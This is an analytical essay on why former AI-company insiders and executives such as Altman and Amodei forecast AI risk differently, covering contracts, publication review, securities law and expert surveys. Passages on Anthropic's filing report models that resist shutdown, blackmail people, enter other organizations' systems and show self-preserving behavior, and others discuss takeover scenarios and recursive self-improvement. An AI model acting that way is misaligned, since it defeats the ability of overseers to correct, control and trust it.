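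Kokotajlo says he left because he had already lost confidence, so he must have been critical for at least a short time while still an employee. Leaving allowed him to voice that criticism publicly, and he could continue because he had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have restricted him.

His readers changed as well. While he worked at OpenAI, he wrote about AI takeover on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss it, and a comment there was unlikely to worry the company's customers. "AI 2027" had a professional writer, its own website and national press coverage. We don't know whether OpenAI would have let an employee publish it. He also gained co-authors, a staff and time for research, any of which might explain why he finished the story in 2025 after abandoning it in 2021.

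### Altman in 2015 and 2023

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups. He wrote two posts on his personal blog that year about "superhuman machine intelligence", which a LessWrong user later reprinted as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. He called such intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely, but less likely to kill everyone.

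He warns that developers usually give a program something to optimize, and he had learned as a student that programs often achieve it in ways nobody predicted. A superhuman AI could harm people without hating them, much as we wash our hands without hating bacteria. It might need resources that people are using, or they might be in its way. He writes that "it may not be possible" for humanity to survive the development of such a machine.

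The second post asks governments to regulate:

1. They should watch for groups that are developing superhuman AI, and companies should regularly show regulators what their systems can do.
2. They should require safeguards against accidents, such as keeping advanced systems off the internet, letting outsiders review the code, and making self-improving software wait for a person before each new round.
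3. The first superhuman AI should have rules that forbid it to harm humanity or do anything except detect other such systems.
4. They should fund groups that comply, especially those that do safety research.
5. They should work out a long-term plan for living alongside superhuman AI.

Altman admits that nobody knew how to carry out the third item, and that the second would probably prevent only accidental errors. The idea of making software wait before each round of self-improvement resembles the delay between models that Amodei proposed in November 2026. The two ideas may be connected, since Altman thanks several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario".

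By 2023 Altman had been running OpenAI for years, and ChatGPT had just become famous. Altman wrote *Planning for AGI and beyond*, although it appeared on OpenAI's site and uses "we".

| | 2015, before OpenAI | 2023, as chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| How bad it could be | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | "Grievous harm to the world"; OpenAI will operate as if the risks are existential |
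| How it could happen | AI wipes people out while pursuing some other goal | Misaligned superintelligence, or a dictatorship with a decisive lead; no further detail |
| Benefits | Real, but "not the default case" | So great that stopping forever is neither possible nor desirable |
| When | Probably decades away, but very hard to say | No date |
| Who should act | Governments, with a new American agency | Mostly the developers, with independent audits; governments should have insight into large training runs |
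| Brakes on development | A person approves each round of self-improvement | Perhaps outside review before training, and a limit on the growth of computing power |

Altman still takes the danger seriously in 2023, and his sentence about existential risk is stronger than anything in his 2024 and 2025 posts. But someone who read only the 2023 text wouldn't learn why an AI might kill people. Altman also now presents the benefits as the reason for going ahead, where earlier he had presented them as an optimistic possibility.

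Altman's call for regulation became weaker in some ways and stronger in others. In February 2023 he mostly described what developers ought to agree among themselves, with tentative phrases such as "it may be important". But he was more specific than in 2015 about what to limit. He wanted public standards for when a company should stop training a model or withdraw one from use, and he expected that AI companies would need to slow down together at critical moments. Three months later he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency to inspect the most advanced AI projects. That went further than his 2015 posts, which asked each government to regulate separately.

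A chief executive risks little by supporting regulation in general, though. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 the following year is better evidence of what regulation it would accept, because that bill might have become law. It doesn't prove Altman was insincere in 2023, since someone can want regulation and think a particular bill is bad. But a company that keeps asking for rules while opposing the ones proposed gives people reason to question whether it wants them.

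### What the draft of 2023 adds

We can see some of what Altman removed from his draft before publication, which we usually can't do with an executive's writing. He sent the draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless its developers change course. Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* sets much of the draft beside the published version.

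Altman published the draft's sentence about operating as if the risks were existential without changing it, and he kept the one about grievous harm. Some of his edits made the post more cautious. He added that safety needs to progress faster relative to capabilities, and he weakened a claim that gradual releases would "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right, changing the verb to "minimize". Soares thought Altman had made room for more points of view without changing his own mind on the main disagreements.

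Nothing here suggests that a lawyer deleted the alarming parts. But Soares hid several passages at Altman's request, including some that Altman had cut, so we can't tell whether the hidden passages were more or less frank. Altman was also unlikely to show a well-known critic anything he would hate to see published.

Altman's evidence had changed as well as his job. In 2015 he was speculating about machines that nobody knew how to build. By 2023 OpenAI had trained models to follow instructions fairly well, which could reasonably make someone less afraid of software that ignores what people want. He had also gone from writing for himself to writing for a company with customers and a major investor. But he was not neutral in 2015 either, since he co-founded OpenAI later that year and may already have had something like it in mind.

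His position doesn't easily explain all of this, because the tone of his later writing changed twice while he held the same job. As OpenAI's chief executive, he called the risks existential in 2023, wrote in 2025 that the singularity would probably feel manageable, and warned in April 2026 of machines that people can't control.

### What Altman told his staff in October 2026

Altman spoke to OpenAI's employees in the week of 13 October about how the race to build superintelligence might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported the meeting a few days later. The accounts in other outlets agree on what he described:

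- An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency audits powerful AI systems before release and monitors the use of computing power. Altman reportedly preferred this.
- In what he called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the leading AI companies merge or work under one organization, as physicists from many countries do at CERN. They would then have nobody to race against.
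- In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company is first to build AI that improves itself, and becomes powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that Altman said of the "Eliezer plan", "Obviously I think that one's terrible." Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) adds that he included it only for completeness.

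The Information's summary describes the three options as proposals that the industry has discussed for developing AI safely, but some of the coverage made Altman's remark sound like a confession that one company might soon control everything. According to HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力*, Yudkowsky argues that whoever first controls superintelligence must act decisively to stop others from building a dangerous one. He meant this to prevent extinction, whereas Altman seems to have presented it mainly as a monopoly. A source cited by Inc. Russia said some employees took the remark as a dig at Anthropic, which they associated with Yudkowsky.

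Altman told his staff much the same about the dangers as he told the public. He had talked about concentrated power on a podcast in July. In mid-September he said publicly that the two main risks were losing control of AI and letting a few organizations control it, and he called for independent evaluation of advanced systems. OpenAI itself had proposed the international agency in 2023.

He was less encouraging about what OpenAI would do. He complained that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI development and hardly any workable ones, and he said OpenAI couldn't risk losing ground to its competitors. A month earlier he had publicly agreed with Amodei about pacing. He wasn't contradicting himself, since he could want everyone to slow down and see no practical way to arrange it, but people who knew only his public statement would probably have thought he was closer to acting on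 it. He also told staff that OpenAI would decide within about a year which path to support, which is surprisingly slow given that the company had publicly proposed one of them more than three years earlier.

I wouldn't treat the meeting as a view of what Altman privately believes.

Employees are an audience too, and some at OpenAI had begun to doubt the company's safety strategy after three safety researchers left, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and a chief executive in that position has to expect that anything he tells staff may reach a reporter. Every account depends on The Information's unnamed sources. The least flattering admission wasn't new, because Pachocki had already written in September that OpenAI was pursuing recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier.

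The companies' actions may be easier to judge than either version of Altman's remarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body to regulate themselves, modeled on the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Infobae gives a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027, but Inc. Russia reports that the companies hadn't agreed on key questions. Meta and Nvidia opposed the body, arguing that it would protect the three companies from smaller competitors.

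### Brundage and the freedom to publish

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its employees write, and had helped draft OpenAI's rules on this. But the limits on publishing had become too much for him. He also said it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working there.

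Brundage says that his job restricted what he could publish, which is more direct evidence about the effects of employment than anything in Kokotajlo's or Altman's forecasts. But this is one man's account, and he gave other reasons for leaving, including that he wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry.

Brundage's main policy position after leaving OpenAI was that independent auditors should examine frontier AI companies, and he founded an institute, AVERI, to promote this. But he had already recommended outside audits in 2020, in a report he led while at OpenAI, and Altman endorsed them in 2023. Brundage therefore didn't need to leave to support audits, though leaving gave him more time and independence to argue for them. His incentives also changed, since running AVERI gives him his own reasons to want more auditing.

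### September 2026: leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic within days of the September essays by Pachocki and Amodei, so timing can't easily explain his one disagreement with Amodei, over whether Anthropic should slow down on its own. But Coxon and Amodei are different people, and a researcher doesn't have to answer for what happens to the company if it falls behind.

They disagree about the decision that would hurt Anthropic most, which is where we would expect a chief executive's job to influence their view. But the disagreement may not have been permanent, since by the end of November Anthropic had delayed its next model without waiting for its competitors.

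More than 1,100 serving employees of AI companies also signed an open letter that September, "Pacing the Frontier", so staff didn't have to resign to take a public position on the subject. Signing was probably safer than it would have been a year earlier. A company would struggle to punish hundreds of people at once, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for slower progress that month. But a letter has to use words that every signatory can accept, so it can include little of any one employee's own forecast dates or first-hand account of problems at work.

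## What contracts, shares and securities law let insiders say

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could ask for slower AI development, but most of them couldn't safely have published internal test results to explain why. Several kinds of rules limit what people at AI companies may say, and some still apply after they leave.

| Constraint | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What breaking it can cost | When it ends |
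|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Current and former staff | Revealing secret technical or business information | Dismissal, damages, sometimes prosecution | Usually when the information becomes public |
| Non-disparagement | Departing staff who sign | Criticizing the company, even from public information | A lawsuit; at OpenAI before May 2024, possibly vested equity | Often never, unless the company releases them |
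| Publication review | Current staff | Publishing work the company hasn't approved | Discipline or dismissal | On leaving |
| Duty of loyalty | Directors and senior officers | Putting their own interests ahead of the company's | Removal or a lawsuit | Mostly on leaving office |
| Share-offering rules | The company and people speaking for it | Promoting the shares outside approved documents | A delayed offering; refunds to buyers | By custom, about 25 days after the offering |
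| Fraud rules | Anyone whose statements investors rely on | Misleading investors about something important | Damages and fines | Never |

### Secrets and Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Under a confidentiality agreement, a former OpenAI researcher may write that AGI will arrive in 2027 and that the company is reckless, but he may not describe an unpublished training method or what an unreleased model can do, even if that is his best evidence. Trade secret law would forbid much of this disclosure even without a contract. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner still know the secrets they leave out of their forecasts, so readers can't tell how much those secrets influenced the dates.

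The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. In June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this secret, because the company had publicly given its Superalignment team a four-year goal.

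He believes the real reason was a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate, which he had shared with board members. He says the company first gave him a warning for the memo and later told him it was why he was being fired instead of warned again. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he described its security.

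Both sides agree that he sent an internal document to outsiders. Without seeing it, we can't tell whether it contained real secrets. But if he is right about the disputed line, OpenAI treated a forecast as confidential. He soon published much the same forecast himself.

### Criticism and vested equity

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose equity that had already vested.

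Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times valued his equity at about $1.7 million, which he said was about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would risk that much for the freedom to criticize a former employer. If he had signed, he could probably still have published a scenario about a fictional company, but not his claim that OpenAI was acting recklessly.

The day after Piper's article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Piper then reported that company documents with similar powers carried his signature. This doesn't prove he had read the relevant clauses, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises not to disparage it, unless the company had made the same promise in return.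 This let Kokotajlo keep his equity and speak freely.

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms and hadn't made clear that people could disclose those terms. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them from its standard agreement, and wouldn't enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Former staff might prefer a signed release because Anthropic can change the policy, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

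Equity can also discourage criticism without any contract. Former employees who still hold shares lose money if their warnings frighten investors or lead to strict regulation. Before a company goes public, they may need its permission to sell. Piper reported that OpenAI could exclude people from the sales it organized, which gave it influence even over former staff whose equity was safe. A stock market listing largely removes that influence once any temporary limits on selling expire.

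### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them stayed anonymous, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because these mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the dangers of AI weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to:

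- stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization
- allow public criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee and a manager may disagree about whether the other channels have failed, and disclosure can't be undone. The request also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to protect AI research like a defense project, since the stricter secrecy that would hinder spies would also make it harder for staff to warn the public.

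California acted first with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

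The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An engineer with other duties who notices a problem may not qualify, and the protection does not give anyone a right to publish evidence in an essay.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, stop companies from making them sign away their rights, and let people who suffer retaliation seek their jobs back and double their lost pay. OpenAI was still including whistleblower protections in its own proposal for a federal law in June 2026, which suggests that Congress hadn't passed the bill by then.

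The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects former employees and, in some cases, people who go public, for instance if the authorities didn't act on their report or if the danger is imminent. But the report has to concern a breach of the law, and an employee in San Francisco may not be able to rely on the directive.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its staff another protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from punishing employees for telling regulators, Congress or a supervisor that the company is deceiving shareholders. An employee who thinks Anthropic is making a dangerous model can't use this law unless the company has also misled investors about it.

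### Review before publication

Most AI companies review research before employees publish it. They have good reasons to do this, such as protecting secrets and catching errors, but outsiders seldom learn when a reviewer objects to findings for being embarrassing. Miles Brundage gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous research and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal memo that the company should publish on hard subjects but also build solutions to the problems.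 OpenAI told WIRED that the team did rigorous work on the benefits and disruptions of AI, and that its scope had expanded.

Kwon's memo can be read as a reasonable wish to help or as an excuse to hold back bad news. WIRED did not identify a finished paper that OpenAI refused to publish, which would have made it easier to tell which reading is right.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews of research papers and delayed some on generative AI by six months. One employee said the company had blocked research that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with competitors' models. But the same employee said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, so the reviewers weren't only protecting Google's reputation.

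Company review before publication limits researchers much more than it limits chief executives. Amodei and Altman can warn of job losses, while an economist working for either might need approval to publish supporting evidence. An executive's forecast may therefore be franker than a researcher's paper but less well supported.

### What executives owe the company

Directors and officers must act loyally and carefully on behalf of their company. They can criticize it, but they have to be able to defend what they say as in its interest. In 2023, Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her that the paper could hurt the company while federal regulators were investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis.

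Amodei has more freedom to speak than most chief executives. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei can therefore defend a warning that costs the company money as part of that purpose.

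Ordinary shareholders also can't easily remove him, because a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust generally elects a majority of the board. Shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike an essay, or sue if they think it misled them.

But Amodei's words can still hurt the business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists his reputation among the risks in the filing. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warns that disagreement with its political or social positions could harm it, as could failing to take a position. Executives at other companies presumably face the same problem, but few have to describe it to investors.

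### What Amodei could publish around the share offering

American law restricts how a company can promote its shares before investors have an official prospectus, which sets out the company's finances and risks. Regulators interpret "promote" broadly, so an interview that never mentions the shares can break the rules if it builds enthusiasm for them. An interview with Google's founders appeared in *Playboy* shortly before the company went public in 2004, and Google had to add the text to its registration documents. Buyers can demand their money back after an illegal offer, which would have been a serious threat to Anthropic, since it raised $81.3 billion, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

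| Date in 2026 | Event | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft registration | A short notice of the plan, but no offers to the public |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Policy arguments that don't promote the shares |
| 26 October | Anthropic files publicly | Spoken offers; written offers only through the prospectus and other permitted documents |
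| 19 November | The shares begin trading | Sales, with the final prospectus |
| 25 November | Amodei replies to critics on X | Accurate statements that don't serve as an improper offer |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes the second pacing essay | The same |

A company can say little about a share offering at the draft stage. In its 1 June notice, Anthropic said that it had submitted a draft, that the number and price of the shares weren't set, and that the notice was not an offer to sell them.

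Amodei published his September essay 44 days before the public filing. A legal safe harbor covers statements made more than 30 days before a filing if they don't refer to the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to prevent their further distribution during those 30 days. We don't know whether Anthropic relied on this rule, but the essay's timing would have met the 30-day condition.

By the time of the second essay, the registration had taken effect and Anthropic had sold the shares. Companies often stay quiet for about 25 days after an offering, while dealers must still make the prospectus available to buyers. The law doesn't require this silence, and Amodei published eleven days after trading began. He could propose legislation, warn about extinction and describe Anthropic's safety measures, as long as his statements were accurate and he didn't use the essay to sell shares. He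 also couldn't give selected investors important news before everyone else.

Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model was probably important news. If the company had made it before selling the shares, the prospectus would probably have needed to mention it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic added text about AI safety to an amended filing in early November.

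These rules can also put an executive at a disadvantage in public arguments. On 16 November, three days before Anthropic's listing, Altman attacked the idea of curing cancer in exchange for living like a pampered labrador with no control over one's future. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026) reports that Amodei replied to such criticisms on 25 November, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to hand their free will to AI. But he was answering an Axios article about the criticisms, so he may not have been waiting for the offering to end.

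The offering rules are mainly meant to stop companies from talking up their shares, so they restrict optimism more directly than warnings. They can't explain why an executive would leave out a serious danger. Lawyers may still advise against saying anything memorable, but on the first day of trading Amodei told investors that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us" and repeated his optimistic 2024 forecast for medicine.

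### The prospectus beside the essays

Unlike an essayist, a company selling shares to the public must describe the important risks to investors in its registration statement. Buyers can sue if the statement omits something the law requires. Outside such documents, the main fraud rule is narrower. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that an omission breaks that rule only if it makes a statement misleading.

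In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would put "we might cause the end of civilization" into an offering document. Anthropic's filing uses conditional language, warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

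| Subject | Amodei's essays | Anthropic's filing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Explains how training can produce destructive aims and reports experiments on Claude | Models could resist shutdown, blackmail people or enter other organizations' systems |
| Pace | A dangerous swarm could exist within 6 to 12 months | AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |
| AI that builds AI | The law should slow it | It could pass on hidden faults, but the business depends on it |
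| How far safeguards can help | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | Anthropic can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate |
| Who should slow down | Everyone, though Anthropic takes some steps alone | The whole industry |

The filing is less reassuring about safeguards than Amodei's November essay. Anthropic tells investors that it makes judgment calls about whether models are safe enough to release and may fail to recognize capabilities that it should restrict. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than it could insure against. This means Anthropic may be unable to pay for the harm it does, but the warning is in the filing because investors might lose money.

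The filing also has to cover problems that have already occurred. Some courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by saying something "could" happen when it already has. Anthropic discloses that some of its models have shown self-preserving behavior. It also discloses that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. The filing therefore reports the company's own failures better than most executives' forecasts do.

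The length of the risk section is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's managers are. Companies have good legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, because an extra warning does them little harm and an omission can lead to a lawsuit. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. When a document lists extinction alongside losing key employees, readers can't tell how likely Anthropic thinks either is.

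The passages journalists have quoted contain no date for powerful AI and no probability of catastrophe, whereas Amodei's September warning about a swarm included a date. Lawyers have a legal reason to avoid such figures, because the usual protection for companies' forecasts doesn't apply to an initial public offering.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and the sacrifices it would make for safety. In the November essay, by contrast, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission. Such sacrifices can attract readers who care about safety, but they can also worry investors who care about returns.

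Anthropic's filing and Amodei's statements cover different aspects of AI that builds its own successors. In the filing, Anthropic says that each version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company says it would fall behind competitors without it. On 25 November, Amodei conceded that recursive self-improvement might need limits and that it wouldn't be safe to let Claude do it alone. Five days later he asked Congress for a speed limit, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

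Anthropic's finances may explain why it wants everyone to slow down together. Rijo reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash. A delay of several years would therefore threaten the company in a way that a six-week delay wouldn't.

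The essays cover how AI could escape control, and what governments should do about it, better than the filing does. In the filing, even public disasters matter mainly because they could "adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus covering the risks to everyone except investors. Rules for such a prospectus could require, for example, the company's own estimate of the chance that people lose control of its models, which neither the essays nor the filing now have to include.

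Anthropic's staff could evidently be blunter in public than its lawyers. In September, a few weeks before the offering, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he and colleagues sincerely believed AI could kill all humans. The State of AI notes that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future ones capable of recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic issued no corporate response.

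## Explanations other than employment

While working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, so a job at an AI company doesn't always stop people from stating their worst fears. Former insiders' forecasts may differ from executives' for reasons other than employment. Five seem plausible, and each implies a prediction that could turn out wrong.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
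|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who leave were already more worried than colleagues who stay | Many equally worried people stay |
| Genre | The same person sounds more dramatic in a scenario than in a plain forecast | Authors disagree just as much when they write in the same form |
| Audience | An executive tells investors, staff and legislators different things | All of them hear the same account |
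| Information | People inside AI companies forecast differently from well-informed outsiders | Both give the same answers to the same questions |
| Strategic position | Executives favor rules that suit their company's place in the market | An executive asks for a rule that helps competitors catch up |

### Who leaves and who starts a company

The selection explanation fits Kokotajlo well, since he had drafted an AI takeover scenario before he joined OpenAI, but it fits AI company staff in general less well. More than 1,100 of them signed the September letter on pacing, so many worried people stay. Those who leave may differ from them mainly in how much they trust their employer or in whether they can afford to leave.

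Selection may matter more among executives. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within years has more reason to start an AI company than someone who expects modest improvements, so we should expect the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to give early dates even if they had nothing to sell. Altman was already writing about the dangers of superhuman AI before he co-founded OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, came to AI from social media and is much less alarmed than Altman or Amodei. This difference is consistent with selection, but Zuckerberg also runs a very different business, which could also explain it.

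### The same questions for everyone

Surveys avoid the problem of genre because everybody answers the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Its 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

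Forecasts by people in the industry did not stand out from those of other experts, though they should have if people in the industry knew something that made them expect faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

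*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past trends implied.

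This is fairly good evidence against the information explanation, but only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. An ordinary engineer may also know little about their company's best unreleased model. A survey of the few people who see such models would be a better test, although they are probably the least free to answer.

A second survey shows how much genre could matter. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public to predict American economic growth. Participants gave their overall forecast and then a forecast that assumed rapid AI progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s:

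| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The AI specialists' forecast rises by 2.3 percentage points when they assume rapid progress, while the largest gap between any two groups' overall forecasts is half a point. Forecasts in this survey therefore varied more by question than by group.

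A scenario such as "AI 2027" mostly answers the second kind of question. A reader who compares it with an ordinary economic forecast may mistake the difference in questions for a difference in belief. The comparison can't isolate AI company staff, though, because Karger and colleagues combined 27 people from the industry with 25 policy specialists in most of their results.

Genre also can't explain why executives who write the same kind of essay disagree with each other. Zuckerberg and Amodei both published long essays on AI policy in the summer of 2026 and wanted nearly opposite policies.

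### Dates from outside the companies

The expert panel expects AGI decades later than either former insiders or executives do. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
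- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century lowers the experts' overall forecast to roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

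Part of the gap comes from the definition. An AI that did most office work very well but failed in a few occupations would not count, and neither would one that cost ten times as much as a person. But Amodei's "powerful AI" is also a demanding standard, and he thinks AI will probably meet it within a few years, so the definition can't explain a gap of two decades.

The panel may also be too cautious. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. AI had made more than four fifths of the expected gain with almost eight months left. This result favors the people who expected faster progress, though one benchmark doesn't show that AGI is near.

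Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter predictions, are much earlier than the panel's. In a 2026 copy of its question list, about 1,900 forecasters had a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, and the middle half of their distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. This is close to what the former insiders and executives expect.

Metaculus uses a different definition, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes as too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The definition requires progress in robotics, which an AI doesn't need for remote work, but doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Thirty-three superforecasters used the same definition in 2022 and gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, though they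 answered before ChatGPT came out.

The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025 and April 2033 in the copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, and it later returned to 2030. Kokotajlo also pushed his dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. Few of the 1,900 Metaculus forecasters can have worked at a frontier company, so public evidence about AI progress is the most likely reason for both changes.

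Metaculus forecasters disagree with Kokotajlo more about how dangerous AGI would be than about when it will arrive. They gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, whereas he gave a 70% chance of extinction or another catastrophe. His forecast covers more outcomes than theirs, only 168 people had answered the extinction question, and nobody could receive credit for correctly predicting extinction. But the contrast shows that someone can expect AGI almost as soon as Kokotajlo does without sharing his fear of it.

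### Zuckerberg's case for giving it to everyone

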